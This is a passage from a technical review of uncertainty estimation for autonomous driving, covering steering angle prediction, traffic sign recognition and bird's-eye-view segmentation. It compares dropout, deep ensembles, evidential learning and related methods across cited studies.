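The output of steering angle prediction, a single angle, is as simple as that of any driving task, but the right answer is harder to define. A traffic sign has one correct label and the car ahead is at one distance, whereas a driver who reaches a fork or an obstacle may have two good angles to choose from, with bad ones in between. A recording of the drive contains only the angle the driver chose.

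Steering errors also build up, whereas a sign classifier's wrong label does not by itself affect the next photograph. Suppose a car with 2.7 m between its axles travels at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) with its front wheels turned one degree too far to the left. Without correction, the car will be about 0.6 m off its path after one second and 2.3 m off after two, because the error changes the car's direction as well as its position. The next image then comes from a position that human drivers seldom reached, so the network has few examples of how to steer back from it.

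### Two good angles at a fork

Suppose the training data contain many images of one fork in the road. Half the drivers steered about 20 degrees left (−20) and half about 20 degrees right (+20), with a standard deviation of 1 degree within each group.

At a fork, a plain network that minimises squared error learns the average of the left and right steering angles, 0 degrees, and steers between the two roads. Dropout does not reveal the problem, because training penalises squared error under every random pattern of dropped units, and the best single answer under each pattern is 0 degrees. With enough images of the fork, 50 runs all give angles near 0, so the model variance is close to zero. That is the correct result for a measure of model uncertainty, because more images of the fork would not change the average. A deep ensemble of plain networks would also agree on 0 degrees, because each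 network learns the same average.

*Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the effect on an artificial problem with two equally likely outcomes. The paper used a different approximation to a Bayesian network, but model uncertainty also vanished on familiar inputs, even though the predictions fell between the two outcomes.

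A variance head does give a warning by predicting a high variance of 401 around a mean of 0. Of that variance, 400 comes from the distance between each group and the mean, and 1 comes from the spread within the groups. However, the predicted bell curve peaks at 0 degrees, an angle no driver chose. Its 50 per cent interval, from about −13.5 to 13.5 degrees, contains none of the drivers' angles, while its 95 per cent interval, from about −39 to 39 degrees, contains all of them.

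A mixture density network can place one Gaussian at −20 and another at +20, each with a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 1. Its average NLL at the fork is 2.11, compared with 4.42 for the variance head.

| Method | Predicted angle | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network with dropout | 0 degrees | Model variance near 0 |
| Variance head | 0 degrees | Variance of 401 |
| Mixture density network | −20 or +20 degrees, equally likely | Variance of 1 around each angle, 401 overall |

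The mixture helps only if the driving software doesn't average the two curves, which would steer the car straight ahead again. Picking the heavier curve gives a drivable angle, but when the weights are nearly equal, a small change from one image to the next can switch the choice from left to right. Cervera and colleagues point out that the car would need a navigation system to decide which way to go.

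### The shape of the errors on recorded drives

Cervera and colleagues trained steering networks on front-camera images from a public Udacity dataset to test how much the shape of the predicted distribution matters. One network used a bell curve with the same variance for every image, and another used a variance head to predict the variance for each image. A third used a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible functions that can transform a bell curve into almost any shape, including one with two peaks.

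The average NLL on held-out images was −2.00 with the constant variance, −2.76 with the variance head and −2.91 with the flow. The values can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1. The variance head's gain of 0.76 means that it typically gave the true angle about 2.1 times as much density as the constant variance did. A poor choice of constant explains little of this gap. The constant-variance network had a mean squared error of 0.00079, so even the best constant would have given an NLL of about −2.15.

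The flow's further gain of 0.15 is less certain. Each average comes from ten training runs and has a standard error of about 0.1, so the gain is only slightly larger than its own standard error. On these recordings, knowing which images were hard mattered much more than allowing for several good angles. This may be because the dataset, which contains only a short amount of driving, had too few forks for the flow to learn two peaks.

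A model that fits familiar roads better does not necessarily give high uncertainty on unfamiliar ones. In the artificial problem, the flow's uncertainty was lowest outside the range of the training data.

### Dropout, bootstrap ensembles and mixtures

The steering comparison that Arnez and colleagues cite comes from *Calibrating Uncertainty Models for Steering Angle Estimation* (Hubschneider, Hutmacher and Zöllner, 2019). In that comparison, dropout was better calibrated without adjustment than bootstrap ensembles or mixture density networks.

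Arnez and colleagues do not rank full deep ensembles, so the result does not show that dropout beats them. Bootstrap ensembles are not a fair substitute. In the version the survey describes, the members are heads that share the same early layers, which makes them less varied. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found that resampling the data made their ensembles worse.

Dropout's lead without adjustment might not survive recalibration. If a method's intervals are consistently too narrow, an engineer can measure the error on held-out data and widen them. Arnez and colleagues warn, however, that such a correction holds only for data like those used to fit it. They also list a general framework by Loquercio and colleagues among the steering methods, but give it no calibration rating.

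### Uncertainty as a warning of crashes

A steering network's uncertainty might rise before a crash even if its prediction intervals are poorly calibrated. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, looked for this rise in Udacity's driving simulator, where the car travelled at about 15 miles per hour. They processed each image 128 times with dropout. One version of the network predicted the angle as a number. The other classified it into one of 200 bins, each 0.25 degrees wide, which let them calculate entropy and mutual information.

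They labelled 200 images by hand according to whether holding the predicted angle for roughly three seconds would take the car off the road. The variance of the numerical predictions identified unsafe angles only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.64. Mutual information, the measure of disagreement between runs, reached 0.77. The two versions of the network predicted different angles, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the uncertainty measure.

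Mutual information would not have given a warning at the fork either, because the runs could all assign equal probabilities to left and right. The entropy of the averaged probabilities would be high in that case. Mutual information was the best predictor of these simulated crashes, but it is the wrong measure for detecting a choice between two good angles.

In the crash tests, mutual information was high three seconds before 73 per cent of crashes, but also at 28 per cent of moments during normal driving. This false-alarm rate is too high for a car that seldom crashes. If 100 of 10,000 moments were three seconds before a crash, the system would raise 73 correct alarms and 2,772 false ones.

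Michelmore and colleagues report that mutual information first passed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before each of the first five crashes. The longer times are weak evidence of early warning because, with so many false alarms, a high value seven seconds before a crash may be unrelated to it.

### Dropout against deep ensembles

Five years after Hubschneider's study, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) directly compared dropout with full deep ensembles in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They used 265 failures in the Udacity simulator, in which a lane-keeping car left the track. Some failures happened in darkness or extreme weather, others in milder rain, fog or snow, and the rest in sunshine, to cars with deliberately faulty networks.

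The researchers trained the dropout networks and ensembles only on sunny images and set an alarm threshold from the uncertainties measured on sunny drives. They then checked whether the uncertainty exceeded the threshold one, two or three seconds before each failure. Earlier research with the same simulator suggests that three seconds is enough to prevent a failure at 30 miles per hour.

The table shows their results, averaged over the three warning times. The first percentage in each pair is the share of failures detected, and the second is the share of alarms that were correct. SelfOracle, an older method, trains a separate network to reconstruct sunny images and raises an alarm when that network reconstructs an image badly.

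| Method | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty networks | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% | 13.6 ms |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% | 2.5 ms |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% | 12.8 ms |

Dropout detected nearly as many failures as the ensembles but raised far more false alarms. Increasing the number of dropout runs from 32 to 128 did not help. The ensemble of five was also faster, although researchers usually choose dropout to save computing resources. Each steering network is only 4.7 megabytes, so five can easily run side by side, and five runs take less time than 32.

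Grewal and colleagues state in their summary that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few networks. In extreme weather, however, only the ensemble of 50 networks did so; with five or ten networks, 58 per cent of the alarms were false, and SelfOracle did better.

The ensemble of five detected every failure one second ahead, but only 84 per cent three seconds ahead, and 70 per cent in milder weather. The study reports each method at the threshold that worked best on these drives, so all the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new ones. On real roads, where failures are much rarer, a smaller share of alarms would be correct.

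The results do not contradict Hubschneider's, because Grewal and colleagues tested a different kind of ensemble and evaluated alarms rather than calibration. They set each method's alarm threshold from its own uncertainties on sunny drives, so making all of a method's uncertainties ten times smaller would not change its alarms. Dropout may therefore produce better-calibrated intervals and still raise worse alarms.

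### Cars that slow down when uncertain

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) tested whether a car could act on uncertainty warnings in CARLA, a more realistic simulator. Their network chose the most likely of several steering intervals. They sampled many versions of the network from its distribution over weights and calculated the share whose angle was close to the chosen one. The car slowed down when this share fell below 0.7 or when mutual information was high. It braked and signalled for a human to take over when the share fell below 0.6.

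In the test, a stationary vehicle stood 40 m ahead of the car in conditions unlike the training data. The estimated probability of a safe drive was 0.00 without the rule and 0.90 with it, each with a margin of error of 0.05. In familiar conditions, the car drove safely and never requested help, so the rule did not make it needlessly cautious.

However, the test was favourable because the researchers had chosen the thresholds after watching how uncertainty changed as the car approached the obstacle in earlier simulated runs. The figures also come from variational inference, which fits a separate bell curve to each weight, rather than from dropout.

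Michelmore and colleagues compared dropout with other methods on a roundabout, without the stopping rule. Dropout was the only method to drive perfectly in clear weather, the condition it was trained in, but it failed badly in rain. Across all weathers, its probability of staying within the safe area was 0.58, compared with 0.91 for variational inference and 0.77 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that in theory comes closest to exact Bayesian results. The test measured steering rather than uncertainty estimates, but dropout's ranking fell from first to last when the weather varied.

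*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) used uncertainty to control the speed of a real racing car. Its network assigns the track ahead to one of seven layouts, from a hard left through straight to a hard right, rather than predicting a steering angle. Other software plans the path. The network is a random-set neural network, which can give weight to a group of classes, such as "medium or hard left", as well as to single classes. It classified 75.5 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 67.9 per cent for an ordinary network and 56.5 per cent for a Bayesian one.

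The car drove at the requested speed while the entropy of the prediction was below 2.2. It slowed to 90, 80 and then 60 per cent as the entropy rose, and cut the throttle completely at 2.6. These values must be in bits, because with natural logarithms the entropy of seven classes cannot exceed 1.95. The maximum in bits is 2.81, and an even split among four or five layouts has an entropy of about 2.2, so the car slowed only when the network was not far from guessing.

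On an ordinary track, the rule caused brief slowdowns and a few near-stops, mostly in the tighter sections. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, the slowdowns were longer and more frequent. Manchingal and colleagues show that uncertainty can control a real car's speed, but they do not report whether the car left the track less often. They did not test dropout or deep ensembles.

Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) did measure the effect on safety, in a simulator study titled *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their planner turns random noise into 128 possible paths for the next two seconds, and the car brakes when the speeds implied by these paths vary too much. They chose speed over steering partly because the simulator gives the car target points about 30 m apart along its route, which leave little doubt about where to turn,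 even at a fork. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about when to go and when to wait.

On the LAV benchmark, the driving score rose from 76.4 to 78.1 with the braking rule, and collisions with vehicles fell from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. The driving score combines progress with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. On Longest6, a benchmark with denser traffic, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car ran out of time more often and the driving score dropped from 62.6 to 61.9. Scores varied by about 5 points between runs, and with 27 runs per setting, either change in score could be due to chance.

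Wintel and colleagues also checked whether the car was safer on LAV only because it drove more slowly. A constant reduction in speed could raise the driving score by a similar amount, but it caused more timeouts. This suggests the rule made the car brake at better moments, though the benefit was small. They have not yet compared their planner with established uncertainty methods.

### From recorded images to the road

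Researchers usually measure calibration on recorded images, where the network's output doesn't affect the next image. On the road or in a closed-loop simulator, each steering command does affect it. Michelmore and colleagues cited this as their reason for choosing alarm thresholds from simulated runs of their own controller. Images recorded under another driver may show positions that the controller would rarely reach and omit others that it does reach.

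Even Grewal and colleagues' 2024 comparison of dropout and ensembles has this weakness. They took the failures from an existing collection of simulated drives but trained new networks to estimate uncertainty, so the uncertainty scores appear to come from networks that were not steering when the car left the track.

Averages over a recording can also hide failures at the most dangerous moments. If forks in the road make up 1 per cent of the images, they can change the measured coverage of any interval by at most one percentage point, so a network with useless intervals at every fork could still look well calibrated overall.

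A model's accuracy on recorded drives is well known to be an imperfect measure of how it drives. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driving model of the driver-assistance system openpilot, reports that high scores on recorded drives only weakly reflect closed-loop driving. Before further training, the model could keep its lane and follow another car but could not turn at intersections. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) adds that predictions that change too much from one moment to the next can make the car unstable. Calibration tests that treat each image separately cannot detect such changes.

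Good calibration on recorded images is thus weak evidence that an uncertainty estimate will help a car drive safely. None of these steering studies reports both how well several methods were calibrated on recordings and how safely the same networks drove when they could slow or stop the car. Until one does, dropout's good calibration in 2019 and the ensembles' better alarms in 2024 are not enough to determine which method would prevent more crashes.

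## Traffic sign recognition

Traffic sign recognition is the easiest driving task for most uncertainty methods. An earlier stage of the software usually finds the sign and crops the image around it, so the network only has to choose one label from a fixed list.

Accuracy is also high, which makes the methods hard to tell apart. If a network labels 970 of 1,000 signs correctly, and one method flags 24 of the 30 errors while another flags 27, the methods differ by only three signs, which could easily be chance. *Predictive Performance and Calibration of Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time* (Bodin and Meding, 2023) notes that many networks exceed 95 per cent accuracy in research tests, and suggests that the benefits of a better method may lie in difficult examples, such as partly hidden signs.

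### Remaining error and remaining accuracy

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) compared five methods on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs in 43 classes. The methods included softmax confidence, dropout with 100 runs, an ensemble of seven networks and evidential deep learning.

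The fifth method, learned confidence, gives the network an extra output c between 0 and 1. During training, the network can lower c to get a hint about the right answer, but it pays a penalty for doing so:

p′ = c p + (1 − c) y

L = −log p′(true class) − λ log c

Here p is the network's predicted probabilities, y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and λ sets the penalty for a hint. Suppose λ is 1 and the network gives the true class a probability of only 0.2. The loss is 1.61 without a hint (c = 1) and falls to 1.20 with c = 0.5. If the network gives the true class 0.9, the same hint raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.74. The network so learns to output a low c for images it is likely to get wrong. After training, the network gets no hints, and c serves as its confidence.

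Henne and colleagues wanted measures that suit a vehicle with a fallback mode. The software acts on a prediction if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise switches to a safer behaviour. They defined two rates:

remaining error rate (RER) = certain but wrong predictions / all predictions

remaining accuracy rate (RAR) = certain and right predictions / all predictions

Suppose 930 of the 970 correct predictions in the earlier example are above the threshold, along with 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The RER is then 0.6 per cent and the RAR is 93 per cent. The vehicle uses its fallback for the other 6.4 per cent of signs. A network whose certainty was always below the threshold would have a perfect RER of zero, but its RAR would also be zero and the vehicle would always use its fallback.

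Both rates depend on the network's accuracy as well as its uncertainty estimates, because a more accurate network starts with fewer errors to remove. The RER also counts all errors equally. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives two examples of frequent mistakes that differ greatly in danger. Misreading a speed limit of 20 as 70 could make a car accelerate beyond a safe speed, whereas confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing still alerts the driver.

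### How close softmax came

Henne and colleagues plotted RAR against RER for thresholds from 0 to just under 1. Ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the hardest dataset in the benchmark, accepting an RAR of 75 per cent could reduce the RER from almost 12 per cent to 2 per cent. Learned confidence was a strong second on that dataset, and evidential learning did almost as well as dropout.

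On traffic signs, learned confidence, dropout and softmax performed similarly, all somewhat worse than the ensemble. Henne and colleagues were surprised by how well softmax did. But its curve ended earlier than the others, so no threshold they tried could reduce its RER as far. The highest threshold was about 0.995, so softmax probably gave some wrong labels an even higher confidence.

The paper attributes the good softmax result to the small network it used, which had six layers. On CIFAR-10, softmax was much worse calibrated in VGG16, a larger network, and much less useful for reducing the RER. Softmax might therefore also perform worse on traffic signs with a larger network, but the paper shows this comparison only for CIFAR-10. Learned confidence worked better in VGG16, so its curves come from that network, while the other methods' curves come from the small one.

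Dropout had the opposite problem in VGG16. Its runs gave almost identical outputs on all three datasets, even with additional dropout layers, so 100 runs provided hardly more information than one. The researchers suspect that such a large network learns many redundant paths to the same answer when the images are small and fairly easy.

Evidential learning performed so poorly on traffic signs in both networks that Henne and colleagues left it out of those results. They do not explain why, but the training settings may have contributed as much as the signs themselves.

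The benchmark is weaker evidence about calibration on traffic signs than later accounts suggest. Arnez and colleagues cite it when they rank ensembles first for calibration on signs, but its calibration plots are for CIFAR-10. In those plots, the ensemble was closest to perfect calibration, softmax was often overconfident, and learned confidence and evidential learning often gave low confidence to correct labels. For signs, the benchmark shows only that ensembles had the best trade-off between remaining error and remaining accuracy.

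### Several images of the same sign

A moving car photographs each sign many times, and combining the predictions can remove errors without a better network. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested this on series of ten images of German signs, with realistic rain, darkness, dirt and blur added. Taking a majority vote over the images so far reduced the error rate from 7.89 to 5.57 per cent on average, and to 3.69 per cent by the tenth image.

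Combining the uncertainties is harder. If three images each have a 10 per cent chance of a wrong label, multiplying the chances gives 0.1 per cent. That is correct only if the errors are independent, and mud covering a digit would affect all three images. When Groß and colleagues multiplied the uncertainties, the part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration was five times worse than when they used only the latest image's uncertainty. The overall Brier score did not reveal this problem, because it still improved slightly, from 0.0498 to 0.0490.

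Their own method lowered the Brier score to 0.0356 without making the estimates overconfident. It uses a decision tree to group cases by conditions such as rain and by how well the predictions so far agree, then cautiously estimates each group's error rate from held-out data. The method doesn't need access to the network's internals, so an engineer could add it to any sign classifier. However, all the bad weather and dirt in the test were artificial.

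### Ensembles spread over time

A series of images also offers a way to reduce the cost of an ensemble. Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, trained five networks separately, as for an ordinary deep ensemble, but ran only one of them on each video frame. The first network processes the first frame, the second network the second frame, and so on, starting again after the fifth. The prediction for the sign is the average over the frames:

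p(x) = (1/T) Σ p_σ(t)(x_t)

Here x_t is frame t, σ(t) is the network assigned to it, and T is the number of frames. Each test sequence had 11 frames taken at 15 per second, covering about two-thirds of a second of driving. A full ensemble of five networks needs 55 network runs per sequence, while the ensemble spread over time needs 11, the same as a single network.

The method saves computation but not necessarily memory. The system has to store all five networks, and Meding and colleagues expect that it would have to load at least two at once, which could take twice the memory of a single network. They counted network runs and did not measure speed on a vehicle's computer.

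The networks were trained on signs from several European countries and tested on sequences from the same collection. The table shows the results after temperature scaling. Rare signs are those in classes with at most 500 training images.

| Method | Network runs | Accuracy | Accuracy on rare signs | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, one frame | 1 | 94.85% | 87.42% | 0.0021 |
| Single network, all frames | 11 | 97.34% | 87.70% | 0.0288 |
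| Dropout, one run per frame | 11 | 97.10% | 85.52% | 0.0403 |
| Ensemble spread over time | 11 | 97.60% | 89.53% | 0.0225 |
| Full ensemble of 5 | 55 | 97.64% | 89.41% | 0.0225 |

The spread-out ensemble matched the full one with a fifth of the computation. Most of the gain in accuracy came from using several frames, which added 2.5 percentage points for a single network. Replacing that network with the spread-out ensemble added only 0.26 points. On rare signs the replacement added 1.8 points, but that test had only 625 sequences, so the gain amounts to about 11 signs.

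Averaging over frames made the single network's calibration much worse. Meding and colleagues suggest that averaging lowers confidence even as accuracy rises, and that a temperature fitted to single frames does not suit sequences. This also weakens the ensembles' apparent lead in calibration, because the table compares them only with the temperature-scaled single network. In an earlier thesis, Bodin and Meding report that temperature scaling made the single network's calibration on sequences much worse, and they draw no conclusion about which method is best calibrated on familiar signs.

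Bodin and Meding did not fully test dropout either. They ran it once per frame rather than many times, and did not have time to tune the dropout rate.

### Signs missing from the list

Traffic signs are easy to recognize when they all belong to a fixed list of classes, but a car may meet a sign that is not on the list. Softmax then still divides all its probability among the known classes, so the only possible warning is that no class gets a very high probability. Meding and colleagues tested this with signs from their dataset's "NotListed" class, such as destination signs and rare special signs, which they had left out of training.

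They measured the entropy of each prediction, chose a threshold on half of the sequences, and used it to separate listed from unlisted signs in the other half. Without temperature scaling, the single network classified 89.5 per cent of sequences correctly, compared with 91.0 per cent for dropout and 91.9 per cent for both types of ensemble. With temperature scaling, which fits only one number, the single network reached 91.6 per cent, while the ensembles stayed at about 92 per cent. They chose all the thresholds using examples of unlisted signs, so the thresholds might work less well on kinds of sign absent from those examples.

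Before scaling, dropout had the highest average entropy on unlisted signs, at 3.0 bits, compared with 2.7 for the full ensemble and 2.1 for the single network. But it separated unlisted signs from familiar ones slightly less well than the ensembles did, partly because it also gave familiar signs high entropy.

Every method gave some unlisted signs an entropy near zero. Bodin and Meding found that many of these looked like signs in the training set. Signs for weight, height and length limits are round and white with a red border and black numbers, like many European speed limit signs. Others had arrows like those on mandatory-turn signs, and a few were ordinary signs with the wrong label. A network could therefore confidently classify a height limit as a speed limit, and the members of an ensemble will agree if they have all learned the same resemblance.

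### Damaged, hidden and foreign signs

Recent research has moved towards signs that are harder to recognise. The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the remaining difficulties for closed-list systems as similar-looking classes, regional differences, rare signs, partly hidden signs and poor images.

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these difficulties on more than a million images in 454 classes. ResNet-50, a standard image network, labelled 92.6 per cent of the test images correctly. Its accuracy was 87.7 per cent on crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels and 83.8 per cent on the rarest classes. When trained without any images from the country it was tested on, it scored 95.1 per cent in Belgium but only 84.6 per cent in Poland.

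CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, did better on most of these tests, with 92.9 per cent accuracy on the rarest classes and 97.2 per cent in Poland. Zhao and colleagues report no measures of uncertainty. Still, ResNet-50 makes about 16 errors per 100 signs on their rare-class test, compared with 7 on the full test set, so the rare-class test would provide more errors for comparing uncertainty methods.

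An alternative for hidden signs is to detect the obstruction directly. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a separate classifier that flags signs behind other objects, to distinguish a network's failures from signs that nobody could read. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test in which 30 British signs are covered in stages, leaving from 80 down to 10 per cent of each sign visible. The test is designed for models that describe a sign in words, but its images would also be suitable for testing uncertainty methods, because a good estimate of data uncertainty should rise as less of the sign is visible.

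Unfamiliar signs caused the most serious failures in a test on Indian roads. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) presents a system that recognises 41 classes of sign in live video. It labelled 75 per cent of signs correctly in dense traffic, but only 37 per cent in a video of signs with unusual shapes or lettering and signs outside the 41 classes. The system failed to detect some of these signs, but most of the errors came from the classifier, whose main problem was giving wrong labels with high confidence.

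Mishra and colleagues use softmax confidence to stop labels from flickering between frames. The system locks a label once that label has appeared in at least three of the last five classifications with a high enough average confidence. It then changes the label only if another appears as consistently and with clearly higher confidence. This combination of voting and confidence raised accuracy in dense traffic from 65 to 75 per cent. But the rule can also lock in a confident mistake about an unfamiliar sign, because agreement between frames does not show that the sign belongs to a known class. Mishra and colleagues suggest adding a method that measures how far a sign lies from the training data, but have not yet tested one.

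## Semantic segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel of a street scene instead of assigning one label to a cropped sign. An image from Cityscapes, a dataset used in many segmentation studies, measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so it needs about 2.1 million labels. A network that gets 95 per cent of them right still makes about 105,000 errors per image. This gives researchers many errors on which to compare uncertainty estimation methods, but the errors are not independent.

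### Errors that come in groups

A network that mistakes a truck for a bus may mislabel 20,000 adjacent pixels at once. *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Ma, Rai and colleagues, 2024) lists this dependence between neighbouring pixels among the main difficulties in evaluating uncertainty. The 500 validation images in Cityscapes contain about a billion pixels but far fewer separate mistakes, so a small difference between two methods can still be due to chance.

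Data uncertainty is high at the edges of objects, where one pixel may cover part of a car and part of the road. Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, mapped the uncertainty of dropout networks on Cityscapes. Entropy, which includes data uncertainty, was high along the outlines of cars and pedestrians. Mutual information, which measures model uncertainty, was high inside objects that were hard for the network to classify, such as the bonnet of the recording car. An image's average entropy may therefore depend largely on how many outlines it contains, so a crowded but familiar street could score higher than an empty road with an unknown object on it.

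Rare classes have little effect on averages over pixels. If pedestrians cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels and a network is overconfident by 40 percentage points on all of them, this adds at most 0.2 points to the ECE. Ma and colleagues also found that uncertainty was much higher for rare classes than for common ones, so a single uncertainty threshold for the whole image mostly separates rare classes from common ones, rather than wrong labels from right ones. They recommend reporting results for each class.

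Planning software cannot act on two million pixel scores, and averaging them hides small hazards. If an obstacle covers 0.1 per cent of an image and has an uncertainty of 1, while the rest of the image has 0.05, the average rises only from 0.05 to 0.051. Engineers therefore have to group the pixels into patches, objects or connected regions.

### Accurate when certain, uncertain when inaccurate

Mukhoti and Gal proposed measures based on patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A patch counts as accurate if more than half of its labels are right, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds a threshold, for which they used the average over the validation images. They then calculated two conditional probabilities:

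p(accurate | certain) = n_ac / (n_ac + n_ic)

p(uncertain | inaccurate) = n_iu / (n_ic + n_iu)

Here n_ac is the number of accurate and certain patches, n_ic the number of inaccurate and certain ones, and n_iu the number of inaccurate and uncertain ones. The first probability measures how far the vehicle can rely on patches that carry no warning, and the second is the share of errors that come with a warning.

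Suppose an image has 1,000 patches. Of the 900 accurate ones, the network is certain about 700 and uncertain about 200. Of the 100 inaccurate ones, it is certain about 20 and uncertain about 80. It is then accurate on 700 of the 720 certain patches (97.2 per cent) and uncertain about 80 of the 100 inaccurate ones (80 per cent). Neither figure directly penalises uncertainty about the 200 accurate patches. Mukhoti and Gal's third measure, patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty (PAvPU), does, because it is the share of all patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, here 78 per cent.

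On Cityscapes, an ordinary network was accurate on 95.3 per cent of the patches where it was certain, and uncertain on 70.7 per cent of the patches where it was inaccurate. Dropout raised these figures to 98.7 and 89.6 per cent. After temperature scaling, the two networks had almost the same expected calibration error (0.018 and 0.016), so a comparison of calibration alone would not have shown most of dropout's advantage.

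These dropout figures use entropy. With mutual information, dropout gave a warning for only 67.2 per cent of inaccurate patches, but its PAvPU rose from 78.6 to 82.7 per cent. Which uncertainty score is better depends on whether missed errors or needless warnings matter more.

### A map of the road from above

A planner needs the positions of objects on the ground rather than in an image. Some networks therefore combine images from several cameras into a map of the surroundings seen from above, and label each cell of the map. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared five uncertainty methods on this task, using recorded drives from the nuScenes and Lyft datasets and simulated drives from CARLA.

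They tested three networks that place camera images on the map in different ways. Lift-Splat-Shoot estimates distances and projects image features onto the ground. The Cross-View Transformer learns which parts of each image correspond to which map cells, and Simple-BEV projects points from a three-dimensional grid back into the images.

The methods were softmax entropy, dropout with ten runs, an ensemble of three networks, evidential learning and the energy score. The energy score is calculated from log Σ exp(z_k), where z_k are the network's raw scores. Unlike softmax, it retains the overall size of the raw scores.

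Yu and colleagues also changed the evidential loss. The usual version is

L = ψ(S) − ψ(e_true + 1)

where e_true is the evidence for the right class, S is the total evidence plus the number of classes, and ψ is a standard function called the digamma function. With two classes and evidence only for the right one, L equals 1/(e_true + 1). Raising the evidence from 9 to 99 cuts the loss from 0.1 to 0.01, so training keeps adding evidence for pixels that the network already labels correctly. The network becomes overconfident.

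The new loss uses an idea from focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary classification loss, −log p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the right class. This factor reduces the influence of pixels the network already classifies well. With γ = 1, raising the evidence from 9 to 99 lowers the new evidential loss by only 0.017, compared with 0.09 for the previous loss. Yu and colleagues' full method also gives more weight to pixels with little evidence and trains the network to output almost no evidence for a set of example unknown objects.

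The table shows the results for finding vehicles in nuScenes with Lift-Splat-Shoot. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted and true vehicles overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The unknown objects were motorcycles, and the example unknown objects were bicycles. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision (the share of flagged pixels that are unknown) over different levels of recall (the share of unknown pixels that are flagged). A random score has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of all pixels that are unknown.

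| Method | IoU | ECE | AUROC, errors | AUROC, unknown objects | AUPR, unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ordinary loss | 0.332 | 0.0089 | 0.909 | 0.584 | 0.00052 |
| Softmax, focal loss | 0.347 | 0.0030 | 0.941 | 0.647 | 0.00056 |
| Ensemble, focal loss | 0.370 | 0.0023 | 0.946 | 0.537 | 0.00025 |
| Dropout, focal loss | 0.347 | 0.0026 | 0.936 | 0.348 | 0.00015 |
| Evidential, usual loss | 0.341 | 0.0043 | 0.819 | 0.717 | 0.00075 |
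| Evidential, new loss | 0.343 | 0.0033 | 0.873 | 0.518 | 0.00034 |
| Energy, focal loss, with examples | 0.346 | 0.0047 | 0.951 | 0.821 | 0.0444 |
| Evidential, usual loss, with examples | 0.343 | 0.0034 | 0.838 | 0.889 | 0.315 |
| Evidential, full new method, with examples | 0.356 | 0.0019 | 0.911 | 0.929 | 0.335 |

Yu and colleagues consider evidential learning the most promising approach. Their full method had the best calibration in the table and detected unknown objects best. It took 56 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 147 for the ensemble and 457 for dropout.

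However, the new loss explains only a small part of this success. No method detected unknown objects reliably without seeing examples of them in training, and the new loss made evidential learning worse at detecting them with Lift-Splat-Shoot. Adding the examples raised the AUPR from 0.00075 to 0.315 even with the usual loss. Yu and colleagues trained only the energy and evidential networks with examples, so the ensemble and dropout did not have the same advantage.

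The result also depends on the choice of examples, since bicycles look much like motorcycles. The full method's AUPR fell to 0.215 when the unknown objects were barriers and the examples were traffic cones, movable objects and motorcycles.

Even the full evidential method, with an AUROC of 0.911, was worse than ordinary softmax with focal loss at finding errors among known classes. An earlier comparison by Yang, Yu and colleagues, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Semantic Segmentation*, was more favourable to evidential learning. It tested networks that labelled vehicles, roads, lanes and background in CARLA. With Lift-Splat-Shoot, evidential learning had an AUPR of 0.373 for finding errors, compared with 0.357 for an ensemble of five and 0.333 for softmax.

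### Four methods on a foundation model

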